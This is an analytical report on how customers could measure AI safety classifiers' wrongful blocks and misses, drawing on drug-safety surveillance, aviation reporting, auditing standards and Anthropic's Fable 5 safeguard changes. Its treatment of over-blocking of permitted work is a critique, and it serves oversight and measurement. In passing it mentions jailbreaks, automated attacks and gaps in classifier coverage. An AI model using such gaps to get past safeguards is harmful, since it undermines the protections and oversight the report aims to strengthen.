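Each partner in the Sentinel network, typically an insurer or health system, keeps its own records and controls who can see them. It converts them to a common format, so that a prescription or a hospital stay is recorded the same way everywhere. According to the FDA, a coordinating center writes a program and sends it to the partners, who run it on their own computers and send back de-identified results. By October 2025, according to the Sentinel Initiative, the network covered 138.7 million people whose records were still growing.

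A case from Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) shows how well reports and routine records can work together. The FDA came across a published report of an infant whose blood sugar had dropped dangerously during treatment with nadolol, a heart drug of the type called beta-blockers. A single case couldn't show how often this happened, so the agency used Sentinel to find out how many children took beta-blockers, why they took them, and how many developed low blood sugar. Based on this and other evidence, it added a warning to the drugs' labels.

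A pool of AI customers could handle complaints the same way. Mike Famulare's report that Fable 5 had blocked "hello!" suggested that a data source's name could trigger the biology classifier. If the pool's members had kept logs in a common format, the pool could have sent them a short program to compare block rates in sessions with and without such a data source.

Few of Sentinel's analyses lead to regulatory action. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), minutes of its talks with drug companies, lists 784 analyses since 2016, alongside 12 label changes and one product withdrawal. Many other analyses provided reassurance, which is also useful, or described how doctors used a drug.

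From 2016 to 2024 the FDA judged Sentinel's main analysis system inadequate to assess 333 of 579 safety concerns, or 58%. The FDA attributes most of these failures to gaps in its methods and in the claims data. Insurers collect claims data to pay bills, so a claim may show that a patient had a blood test but not the result. Traffic logs have a similar weakness if a customer designed them for billing or debugging and never recorded the subject of each request.

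Even when the data are good enough, a comparison can go wrong. After the blood thinner dabigatran reached the US market in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. It suspected that doctors were reporting bleeds on the new drug but not on warfarin, an older drug with well-known risks. In 2012 the agency checked with a pilot version of Sentinel and found no more bleeding in new users of dabigatran than in new users of warfarin. Two years later, a larger FDA study of older patients on Medicare found about 28% more major stomach and bowel bleeding with dabigatran, though less bleeding in the brain. The 2012 analysis had not adjusted for differences between the patients who took each drug. A pool would repeat the mistake if it compared two AI models' block rates without separating the subjects people used them for.

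Sentinel is also slow. In October 2025 its figures for 2024 were probably still incomplete, because partners deliver their data at different times.

The FDA now plans to abandon Sentinel's distributed design, the feature that makes it attractive to AI customers. In November 2025 the agency told drug companies that "Sentinel 3.0" would hold the data on a central platform that staff across the agency could use. It cited efficiency and the flexibility to respond to emergencies. Govly's *Award for Sentinel System Bridge Contract Services* (2026) records a bridge contract with Harvard Pilgrim Health Care in March to support the program in the meantime. The change suggests that getting many partners to run every program separately is a burden, even for an agency with a budget and legal authority, both of which a voluntary pool of businesses would lack. It doesn't prove that the distributed design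 failed, since that design had worked well enough for hundreds of analyses.

### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

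The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA knows aviation but has no power to punish pilots. Its analysts read each report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, phone the pilot if something is unclear, and remove names before adding the report to a public database.

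Pilots also get limited immunity. The FAA won't fine a pilot or suspend her licence for a violation if she reported it within 10 days, did not commit it deliberately and has had no other violation in the past five years. The immunity doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA can still put the violation on her record.

AI customers have a similar reason to keep quiet. Suppose an employee at a chemical company rewords a question and unexpectedly gets an answer that the safeguards should have blocked. If her company reports this, the AI company may suspend the account for obtaining forbidden material. A neutral body could take the report, check it with the employee and pass on the weakness without naming the customer. The AI company could also promise not to suspend customers for accidental finds that they report within 10 days.

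Anonymity would be harder to keep than in aviation. The FAA can't look up which pilot misread a chart, but an AI company that stores its traffic can search for the reported exchange and identify the customer. To prevent this, the neutral body would have to describe the weakness without quoting the request or giving its ID, which would make the weakness harder to fix. The promise not to suspend the customer would therefore matter more than anonymity.

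### Where the comparison breaks down

Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries, but a wrongful block rarely injures anyone. It usually delays a user by some minutes, and few people would fill in a form about that. If users had to report every wrongful block, a company whose classifiers wrongly blocked 0.5% of 10 million harmless requests a month would receive 50,000 reports a month, as many as were in the backlog that the FDA took nearly two years to clear. It makes more sense to count blocks automatically and reserve written reports for the few that did real damage or point to an unknown fault.

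Doctors seldom dispute that a patient died, even when they disagree about whether a drug caused the death. But experts can disagree about whether an AI safeguard made an error at all, so a reporting form would have to record which standard the reporter used.

AI safeguards also change much faster than drugs. A pill contains the same drug in September as in March, so reports from both months can go into one total. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in June, July and August 2026. By the time a slow reporting system had collected 30 reports about the June version, nobody would have been using it.

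AI customers' task is easier in other ways. An AI company processes every request and could publish the totals, whereas a drug company doesn't know who took its pills. Doctors have to suspect a side effect and find time to report it, but software can count every marked block automatically. This solves under-reporting for blocks, but not for harmful requests that got through.

### Do AI laws require similar reports?

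Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, organizations that use a high-risk AI system in their work, called deployers, must immediately report any serious incident they identify to the system's provider and then to the authorities. High-risk systems include ones that rank job applicants, grade exams or sort emergency patients by urgency. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

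A wrongful block could occasionally be reportable, because indirect harm counts. If a block stopped an emergency department's triage system and a patient died waiting, the hospital might have to report it. A block that only delayed a toxicologist by ten minutes would not need to be reported. The deployers' duties are not yet in force for most high-risk systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone most of them until December 2027.

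The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. "Serious incident" has the same kind of definition here, so they don't have to report ordinary blocks either.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 89 has also let "downstream providers", businesses that build their own AI systems on someone else's model, complain to the AI Office that the model's maker has broken the Act. Blocking too many harmless requests doesn't break the Act, but Article 53 requires model makers to give downstream providers documentation that explains a model's capabilities and limitations. A software firm whose product failed after an undisclosed change in the safeguards might therefore have a case about the missing information. Its traffic log would be good evidence of when the change happened.

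California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Members of the public, including customers, can report incidents too. But the law covers only extreme events, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk has to threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. A wrongful block would never qualify, and a harmful request that got through would qualify only if it contributed to such an event.

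Voluntary databases accept a wider range of cases. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone or nearly did. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a monitor that scans news stories for incidents. Both depend heavily on the press, so their counts rise and fall with press coverage, as the New Zealand reports on venlafaxine did. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, has a scheme closer to aviation's. Organizations use it to share anonymized reports of AI incidents, with a focus on attacks against AI systems. None of the three collects the number of harmless requests that a safeguard handled correctly, so none could produce a false-positive rate.

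An old rule about medical devices comes closest to covering wrongful blocks. Suppose a company sells a diagnostic device that sends questions to a general-purpose model, and a classifier blocks one of them. The manufacturer has to report the failure to the FDA as a malfunction if it would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if it happened again, even though nobody was hurt this time. The hospital where it happened doesn't have to report anything.

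## Can figures from customers with a stake in the result be trusted?

No law requires businesses to report ordinary wrongful blocks, so any figures will come from customers that choose to publish them. Many of those customers will have reasons to want a particular result.

### What customers stand to gain

Blocks delay customers' work and cost them money, which gives them a reason to call borderline requests harmless. Customers with grievances are also the most likely to volunteer for a study. Suppose 100 customers send equal numbers of harmless requests, and the safeguards wrongly block 4% of requests from ten customers and 0.1% from the other 90, an average of 0.49%. If five of the ten and nine of the 90 volunteer, the volunteers' average will be about 1.5%, three times the true figure, even if everyone counts honestly.

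Some customers also compete with the AI company. Cursor's code editor, for example, competes with Anthropic's coding agent. A firm that sells safety filters would benefit from evidence that the built-in safeguards miss attacks.

Dependence on the AI company creates the opposite pressure. A software firm whose product runs on Claude may withhold an embarrassing figure rather than risk losing access. These pressures may not cancel out, because they affect different customers and differ in strength.

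A biased customer has limited room to distort a false-positive rate. If the research institute's experts had called every blocked request harmless, its false-positive rate would have risen only from 0.43% to 0.5%. That is the block rate, which the AI company can check in its own records. Estimates of misses are much easier to distort. A rival could reduce the safeguards' estimated sensitivity from 100% to 69% by calling one of 3,000 allowed requests harmful.

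However, customers hold records of real work and know why their staff sent each request. They can also study their own logs whenever they like, as a hospital might, without waiting for an invitation.

### Customers and the standards for auditors

Someone who is independent of the AI company can still have a stake in the result. A filter maker that buys nothing from Anthropic still profits if Anthropic's classifiers look weak. A small software firm may not care what the error rate is, but it depends on its supplier and has reason not to upset it. A statistician with no stake in either the company or the result may not know enough virology to judge the requests.

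*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for auditors of the most capable AI systems. The table applies the main standards to a typical customer.

| Standard | Does a typical customer meet it? |
|---|---|
| No direct financial stake in the AI company | Yes, unless it owns shares |
| No heavy dependence on the AI company for revenue | On paper, because the customer pays the company; but its own sales may depend on the model |
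| Freedom from commercial influence | No, because it wants fewer blocks |
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Yes, if it chooses to |
| Expertise in the subject of the requests | Often, in its own field |
| Expertise in evaluating AI | Seldom |
| Deep access to the AI company's private information | No |

In other industries, auditors often count a client as too important if it pays more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit, because there are so few frontier companies to audit. The test in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) fits customers better. It rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, so it would exclude a business that runs its product on Claude.

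Neither this paper nor a second one on auditing treats such businesses as auditors. Brundage and colleagues list assessment groups, law and accounting firms, security testers and government bodies as possible auditors. They mention customers as a source of pressure on AI companies to meet auditing standards. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists five kinds of auditor: the company's internal teams, trusted third parties, regulators, outside researchers and users. Businesses that deploy a model have no category of their own, and the closest is users, whose role is to report failures they come across.

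A hospital with a complete log can also count the requests that went through. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to confirm that the system they tested is the one in service, and they want continuous monitoring of how a company's API behaves. Customers' logs could help with both. It would be sensible for customers to supply the evidence and for people without a stake in the result to judge it.

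### A protocol for sceptical readers

The customers should publish a plan before anyone analyzes the logs. Otherwise, people could draw opposite conclusions from the same data, as they did about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. As Vadlamani and colleagues recount, the news organization ProPublica argued that the tool's false-positive rates were unfair to Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group. The institute's two figures, 85% and 0.43%, could lead to the same kind of dispute. The plan should therefore name the main measure, define "harmless", and say how the analysts will sample blocks and treat retries.

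The study should cover all traffic in a fixed month. If the organizers choose that month by lottery after it has ended, customers can't pick their worst month or send extra requests to provoke blocks. The organizers could also reduce the bias from volunteers by inviting a random sample of customers and reporting how many declined.

Outside experts should judge the requests without knowing which customer sent them or whether the safeguards blocked them. But the experts need to know the purpose of a request, and "vaccine researcher working on Lassa virus" may identify the company. A short standard description of the person's job would reveal less, but the experts would have to trust the customer's description, so someone else should check a few of these descriptions against contracts or project records. If privacy law requires the text to stay at a hospital, the experts may have to work there,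 and they will then know whose requests they are reading.

Request IDs let the AI company confirm that the blocks happened, which a pool can't do from members' counts alone. If a customer had invented 5% of its blocks, checking 60 IDs at random would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one fake. The company has to check the IDs before it deletes its records. An ID can't show that a request was harmless, and the company can use it to identify who took part, which could scare off customers that fear losing access. The company could instead give a neutral body a list of all its blocks that month and have that body match the IDs, so that participants stay anonymous to the company.

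Every customer that registers a plan should publish its result, even if the result makes the safeguards look good. If 20 customers register and only 12 publish, readers will at least know that 8 results are missing.

Brundage and colleagues add that an audited company should have a chance to correct factual errors and have its objections recorded, but shouldn't be able to change the conclusions. They also say that findings should lapse when the system changes.

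### Checking the data too often

Because logs grow every day, a customer can keep testing them and stop when the result looks convincing, which makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose an AI company correctly claims that its safeguards block only 1% of a laboratory's harmless requests. A standard test, done once, might have a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting that claim. But the measured rate drifts up and down by chance, and each extra check is another opportunity to find it unusually high or low. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% with ten evenly spaced checks and about 37% with 100. Zhou and colleagues note that someone who keeps checking forever is certain to reject a true claim eventually.

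The betting method that they recommend for hand-picked tests also solves this problem for ordinary traffic. The laboratory suspects that the true rate is 5%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, after each harmless request, multiplies the stake by:

(probability of the outcome if the rate is 5%) / (probability of the outcome if the rate is 1%)

A block multiplies the stake by 5 (0.05 / 0.01), and an allowed request multiplies it by about 0.96 (0.95 / 0.99). If the company's claim is true, the average multiplier is:

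0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95 / 0.99) = 1

The bet is then fair, so the laboratory can't expect to profit, no matter when it stops. The chance that its stake ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, the laboratory could profit on average by stopping at 20. It can therefore check after every request and reject the claim if the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim.

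If the safeguards blocked five of the first 100 harmless requests, the stake would be 5⁵ × (0.95 / 0.99)⁹⁵, or about 62, and the laboratory could reject the claim. If they blocked only one, the stake would shrink to about 0.08.

A small stake doesn't prove the company right, so the laboratory should place a second bet in the other direction, testing whether the rate is at least 5%. Each allowed request multiplies the second stake by about 1.04, and each block divides it by 5. A run of 73 allowed requests would raise it above 20 and rule out a rate of 5% or more. Zhou and colleagues also pair a test that can prove a failure with one that can show the system passed a particular audit. If the laboratory promises in its plan to publish whichever result it reaches, it can't withhold one that favors the company.

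The laboratory has to count each task only once. If it counted five retries of one blocked question as separate requests, the stake would be multiplied by 3,125. A poor guess also wastes evidence. If the true rate were 1.5%, the first bet would probably lose, even though the company's claim was false. Zhou and colleagues describe more flexible versions of the method that adjust the guess as results come in.

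### How Mozilla's volunteers tested YouTube

The closest precedent for such a study is RegretsReporter, a browser extension from Mozilla. In 2019 Mozilla published 28 stories from people whom YouTube's recommendations had led to disturbing videos, but called them "anecdotes, not rigorous data". The following year it released the extension, which let volunteers report any video they regretted watching. Like NYU's Ad Observer, the extension collected data from people's own browsers, so Mozilla didn't need YouTube's permission.

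According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people in 190 countries installed its extension for reporting videos they regretted watching, and 1,662 of them sent 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021. The extension also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones. Mozilla needed these counts, including those from the 96% who sent no reports, to calculate rates. It found, for example, that the rate of regrets was 60% higher in countries where English is not a primary language.

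Mozilla never defined a "regret", because it wanted volunteers to decide for themselves what counted. It then had 41 research assistants, employed by the University of Exeter, check about a third of the reports against YouTube's own rules. They judged that 12.2% of the videos they checked should not have been on YouTube or should not have been recommended. Most of the complaints were therefore about videos that YouTube's rules allowed, and counting every report as a violation would have exaggerated the number of violations about eightfold. The assistants weren't experts in misinformation, so the 12.2% is a rough figure.

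The most prominent number in Mozilla's report, that 71% of volunteers' reports of regret concerned videos YouTube had recommended, was its weakest. The journalist Casey Newton pointed out that recommendations account for most viewing, so they would account for most regrets anyway (Tubefilter, 2021). Mozilla's own report puts their share of watch time at 70%, almost the same as their share of regrets. Its finding that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for is better evidence, because it allows for how many of each they watched.

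Mozilla acknowledged several weaknesses. Its volunteers weren't typical YouTube users, and it couldn't tell why they reported some videos and not others. It excluded two people who had sent 231 and 109 reports; nobody else had sent more than 65. It also disclosed that Google, which owns YouTube, is the default search engine in Mozilla's Firefox browser in many regions. So Mozilla had a business relationship with the company it was criticizing, as an AI company's customers do.

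YouTube questioned Mozilla's definition of "regrettable" and said it couldn't check the data because Mozilla hadn't shared the full set, according to The Next Web's *YouTube recommends videos that violate the platform’s own policies, study finds* (2021). It said instead that borderline content from recommendations made up "significantly below 1%" of viewing. Outsiders couldn't check that figure either, and it measured something different from Mozilla's. The two sides would have had much less to argue about if the definition had come from YouTube's policy and they had both had records they could match.

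YouTube also said it was exploring ways to bring in outside researchers, but Mozilla did not wait. Its next study, *Does this button work?*, used 22,722 volunteers to test whether YouTube's feedback tools gave people control over their recommendations, and concluded that they didn't. This design was stronger because it tested a specific claim YouTube had made to its users. AI customers could likewise test whether a published claim, such as Anthropic's statement that fallbacks affect under 5% of Fable 5 sessions, holds in their own field.

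### What evaluators inside the company can see

Anthropic also lets outside evaluators examine private information. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August report on behalf of the nonprofit METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review but made no redactions. They agreed that the risk was probably low but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which they could not have learned from any customer's log.

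By then, Anthropic had begun giving METR staff "employee-like access". Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian report on the arrangement (2026) says that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes but can still remove certain kinds of information, including customer data.

An outside reviewer may see evidence that readers can't. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could disclose the redactions, but readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

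Inside evaluators also have conflicts of interest. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough, citing METR's own disclosure that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public, finding in May that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research (METR, 2026).

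These reviews covered misalignment and automated research, not classifier error rates. Inside evaluators and customers would each have evidence about those rates that the other lacks.

| Evidence | Customers | Evaluators with inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent a request, and why | Yes, for their own requests | Usually only what the text reveals |
| Classifier scores and thresholds | No | Yes, if the company shares them |
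| Blocks across all customers | Only those in the pool | Yes, if the company shares them |
| Gaps on the company's internal platforms | No | Yes, if they know where to look |

According to rud.is, Anthropic revised an earlier risk rating after discovering the eleven-month gap in its classifiers on contractors' platforms. Customers could not have seen that gap, because they don't use those platforms. But if the classifiers had failed on the public API, biology laboratories would have noticed almost at once that their requests were no longer being blocked.

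An evaluator inside the company could also make a customers' study more credible. It could draw a random sample from the company's full customer list, so the study wouldn't depend on volunteers. It could then match the request IDs itself, without telling the company which customers took part.

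## How have AI companies responded to reports of errors, and what else could they do?

After users complained about Fable 5, Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in August 2026 and its cybersecurity safeguards in September. Each time, it published one percentage to show the improvement. Customers with good logs could check both figures, but only for wrongful blocks.

### The August biology update

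At the launch in June, Anthropic said it had "deliberately tuned the safeguards to be cautious" and that they were stricter than ideal. In biology, it intentionally blocked almost everything. It expected and accepted many false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

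Complaints followed within hours, and some customers began looking for alternatives. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes. It then generated training data from the new rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful requests and dual-use research. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its own testing.

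The update mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Professional biologists gained little, because Fable 5 still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, a less capable model in biology. Anthropic defends this on the grounds that legitimate drug research can involve the same dangerous steps as an attack. Its example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirmed that Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug development.

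It isn't clear which fallbacks the 85% drop covers. In August the figure was for "biology-related fallbacks". In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as a drop in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose 10 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch were on professional work that Fable 5 still blocks, and the other 90 were on elementary questions. If the 85% covers all biology fallbacks, 15 of the 100 remain, and those on elementary questions fell from 90 to 5, a drop of 94%. If it covers only elementary questions, about 24 of the 100 remain, an overall drop of about three quarters.

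Anthropic did not publish how many requests it tested, where they came from, or the fallback rate before and after the change. Most importantly, it gave no false-negative rate for either version of the classifier, so "generally" could mean that the new one catches 99% of harmful requests or 85%.

### The September cybersecurity figure

Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Part of the drop came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities.

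Elsewhere in the same announcement, Anthropic calls the change "60% fewer false positives". That wording is too generous, because Anthropic had intended to block vulnerability searches. Those blocks were not false positives under the old policy, even if they stopped useful work.

Anthropic hasn't said how much of the 60% drop came from allowing vulnerability searches. If 40 of every 100 earlier interventions had been on those searches, the policy change alone would explain two thirds of the drop, and the better classifier would have removed only 20 of the other 60. A security firm that labelled its requests by type could work out the split for its own traffic. It would also need to count interventions per request, because shorter sessions would reduce the number per session.

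There is slightly more evidence on misses for cybersecurity than for biology. Two outside organizations tested the new cybersecurity safeguards, and Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran automated attacks. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That is reassuring about the worst kind of failure, but it doesn't show what share of harmful requests gets through or whether that share rose.

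### Checking the 85% from outside

Customers could test the August figure by comparing similar traffic from before and after the change. They could use the three full weeks from 13 July to 2 August and the three from 10 to 30 August. These periods leave out the week of the update, whose exact timing is uncertain because Anthropic's post is dated Friday, while The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* puts the announcement on Thursday. The second period also ends before Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September.

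Each customer would use its own topic labels to count biology fallbacks per 1,000 biology requests. For example, a hospital's staff might send 4,000 biology questions and get 800 fallbacks in the earlier period, then send 6,000 and get 180 in the later one.

| | Biology questions | Fallbacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July to 2 August | 4,000 | 800 | 20% |
| 10 to 30 August | 6,000 | 180 | 3% |
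| Change | +50% | −78% | −85% |

The count of fallbacks fell by less than the rate because staff who had stopped using Fable 5 came back. Their new questions may also differ from the old ones, so the hospital should compare rates within narrower groups, such as lab results, drug doses and research. Cybersecurity blocks can serve as a control because Anthropic announced no change to them in August. If they also fell sharply, something else had changed, perhaps the hospital's software.

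This comparison would show whether the update helped people doing real work. But a drop smaller than 85% wouldn't prove Anthropic wrong, because the company measured against the safeguards at launch, and some of the improvement may have come before the update. For instance, "What is protein?" stopped triggering a fallback within days of the June release.

Resending old requests keeps the questions the same. The hospital would resend harmless requests from July with exactly the same text, instructions and earlier messages, and count how many are blocked. This should be acceptable if the contract permits ordinary automated use and nobody rewords a request to get past the classifier.

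Resending only the requests that Fable 5 had blocked would be a mistake, because it would miss any new blocks. Suppose the July log holds 500 wrongly blocked requests and 50,000 harmless ones that went through. The hospital resends all 500, and 75 are blocked again, which seems to confirm the 85% exactly. It then resends a random 5,000 of the others, and 20 are blocked, which implies about 200 new blocks among the 50,000. Wrongful blocks would have fallen from 500 to about 275, a drop of only 45%.

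Borderline requests may also get different results from one day to the next, so the hospital should send each one several times. A customer that waits until December to resend its July requests will measure the combined effect of every change since July, not just the August update.

Customers without old logs could use tests that others ran in June as a baseline. The *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used 120 exam questions with a fixed prompt, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable 5 blocked 32 of the 45 questions on high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine. An 85% drop would leave about five blocks. But with so few questions, five blocks on a rerun would be consistent with a true drop of anywhere from about 67% to 93%. The test could therefore distinguish a large improvement from a small one, but couldn't confirm the published 85%. *Claude's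 Benchmark Problems* offers a weaker baseline, because its 8% fallback rate covers more than biology.

None of these comparisons shows how many harmful requests the classifier misses. To find out, someone would have to send the same harmful requests to both versions of the classifier, and only Anthropic still has the old version.

### Moving experts onto different safeguards

A company can also keep its general classifier strict and give vetted experts a looser one. Anthropic was already doing this by hand in May 2025. It checked whether an applicant's organization was legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure.

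Its Cyber Verification Program now has three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out as follows.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
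| Specialized | Authorized testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Individuals show a passport or similar document. A small penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team access needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent redacted report or client reference. The US government takes part in reviews for the top level. A firm that wants to use the program on its clients' systems needs separate approval for each service.

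Some legitimate applicants will be rejected. Another October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists reasons for rejection that include an organization's legal environment, doubts about its identity, and work mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biologists, giving them models whose safeguards allow more biology work. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop access to Mythos 5.1 under this program. By September, the program had enrolled its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations.

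OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives verified security professionals less sensitive classifiers and a model made for defensive work, according to Vaughan. Applicants must prove their identity and professional role and turn on extra account security. Vaughan also lists complaints about waits of several weeks and separate checks for every team member, and one report of a safeguard blocking the verification itself. These accounts come from a personal blog and users' reports, so they don't establish how common the problems are. For biology, OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* is open to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety controls, security and intended use before giving them access to more detailed answers on dual-use subjects.

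These programs also change the error data. Virologists received 800 of the research institute's 850 wrongful blocks. If they moved to Mythos 5.1, the false-positive rate among the remaining staff would be 0.03%, down from 0.43% for the whole institute. If none of the 150 harmful requests had come from the virologists, the false-discovery proportion would fall from 85% to 25%. Anthropic could truthfully report a 94% drop in wrongful blocks on its general model without changing the classifier.

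The experts left in the general pool would tend to be the hardest to verify, such as foreign laboratories, new firms and independent biologists. Wrongful blocks on them would be a small part of the total and easy to overlook.

A study should therefore report verified and unverified users separately, along with the number who moved between the groups during the period. Customers on Anthropic's API can separate the two groups by workspace, but on Team plans the access applies to everyone. Analysts should also check for administrative mistakes. If an organization exceeds its user limit at one of the two higher levels, all its workspaces lose the adjusted safeguards until it fixes the problem, and its log would show a jump in blocks unrelated to any new classifier.

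Blocks that verified users encounter are unusually good evidence of errors. One approval e-mail, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), limits the safeguard adjustment to the uses that the applicant described. Anthropic therefore has a written list of permitted work and has checked the customer's identity. If a classifier blocks something on that list that Anthropic doesn't prohibit for everyone, the company and the customer have much less to argue about.

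### What happens to a complaint

For most users, the way to report a wrongful block is a feedback button. Anthropic also gives an e-mail address for reporting inaccurate, biased or harmful answers. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* says blocked users can send feedback or ask about access for vetted researchers, but it does not promise a reply. It also mentions some surprising triggers, including long strings of letters and digits that programmers use to identify versions of their code.

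The nearest thing to an appeal is an application for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, recounts that in April 2026 Claude Code blocked a security researcher who had asked about patterns in some configuration options. The error message linked to a form. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form is meant for people who think a cybersecurity block was wrong, but it is an application for different safeguards. Nobody rules on the original block, so neither an approval nor a rejection establishes whether the classifier made a mistake. At that time, organizations with zero data retention couldn't use the form, which shut out some of the customers with the most sensitive work.

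People who report misses can get a much clearer response. Anthropic's bug bounty pays for universal jailbreaks, and in 2025 TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that the program had found one. Anthropic fixed it and paid the researcher $25,000. Someone who finds a narrower weakness, or a harmless question that the classifier always blocks, has less reason to report it.

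Users mostly learn what happened to their complaints from general announcements. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* states that the company regularly updates its classifiers based on how people use its models. Vaughan writes that the volume of feedback affects OpenAI's priorities for retraining, but cites no document for this. OpenAI did publish a release note when it reversed its faulty change to Codex in July.

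A company could improve its responses with little effort by giving each report a number and later attaching one of four outcomes: fixed, intended block, can't reproduce, or not reviewed. A customer who had sent 40 reports could then tell whether the company disagreed with them or hadn't reviewed them. The company wouldn't need to explain why the classifier fired, since that explanation might help an attacker.

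### Other ways to respond to customers' figures

If the institute sent Anthropic its figure of 0.43% and the request IDs, Anthropic's engineers could confirm the blocks and look up the classifier's score for each one, which the institute can't see. They could then tell whether the wrongful blocks were close calls or confident mistakes. The institute would have to give up its anonymity. It would also have to send the IDs promptly, because Anthropic may keep much of its traffic for no more than 30 days.

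Publishing error rates by topic would help customers who can't run their own study. A virology laboratory could see before signing a contract that the classifiers block, say, 40% of harmless virology questions. The AI company would have to pay experts to judge samples in each field, and the rates for topics with little traffic would have wide margins of error. Data on the harmful requests the classifiers miss would help attackers, so the company could give that to an auditor and publish only the rates of wrongful blocks.

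Notices of changes to safeguards would make every customer's log more useful. For example, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard on AI development, and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations (Willison, 2026). If those organizations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard could have altered around 30% of their requests. Anthropic later replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback and recorded the switch in the system card's change log.

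If a company published the same kind of record for every classifier and included a version number in each API response, customers could tell which version made an error. Attackers could also use the record to learn when to try again, but they can already find that out by sending the same few requests every day. The added risk therefore seems small if each entry gives only a date and a broad subject. In an emergency, the company could publish the entry a few days late.

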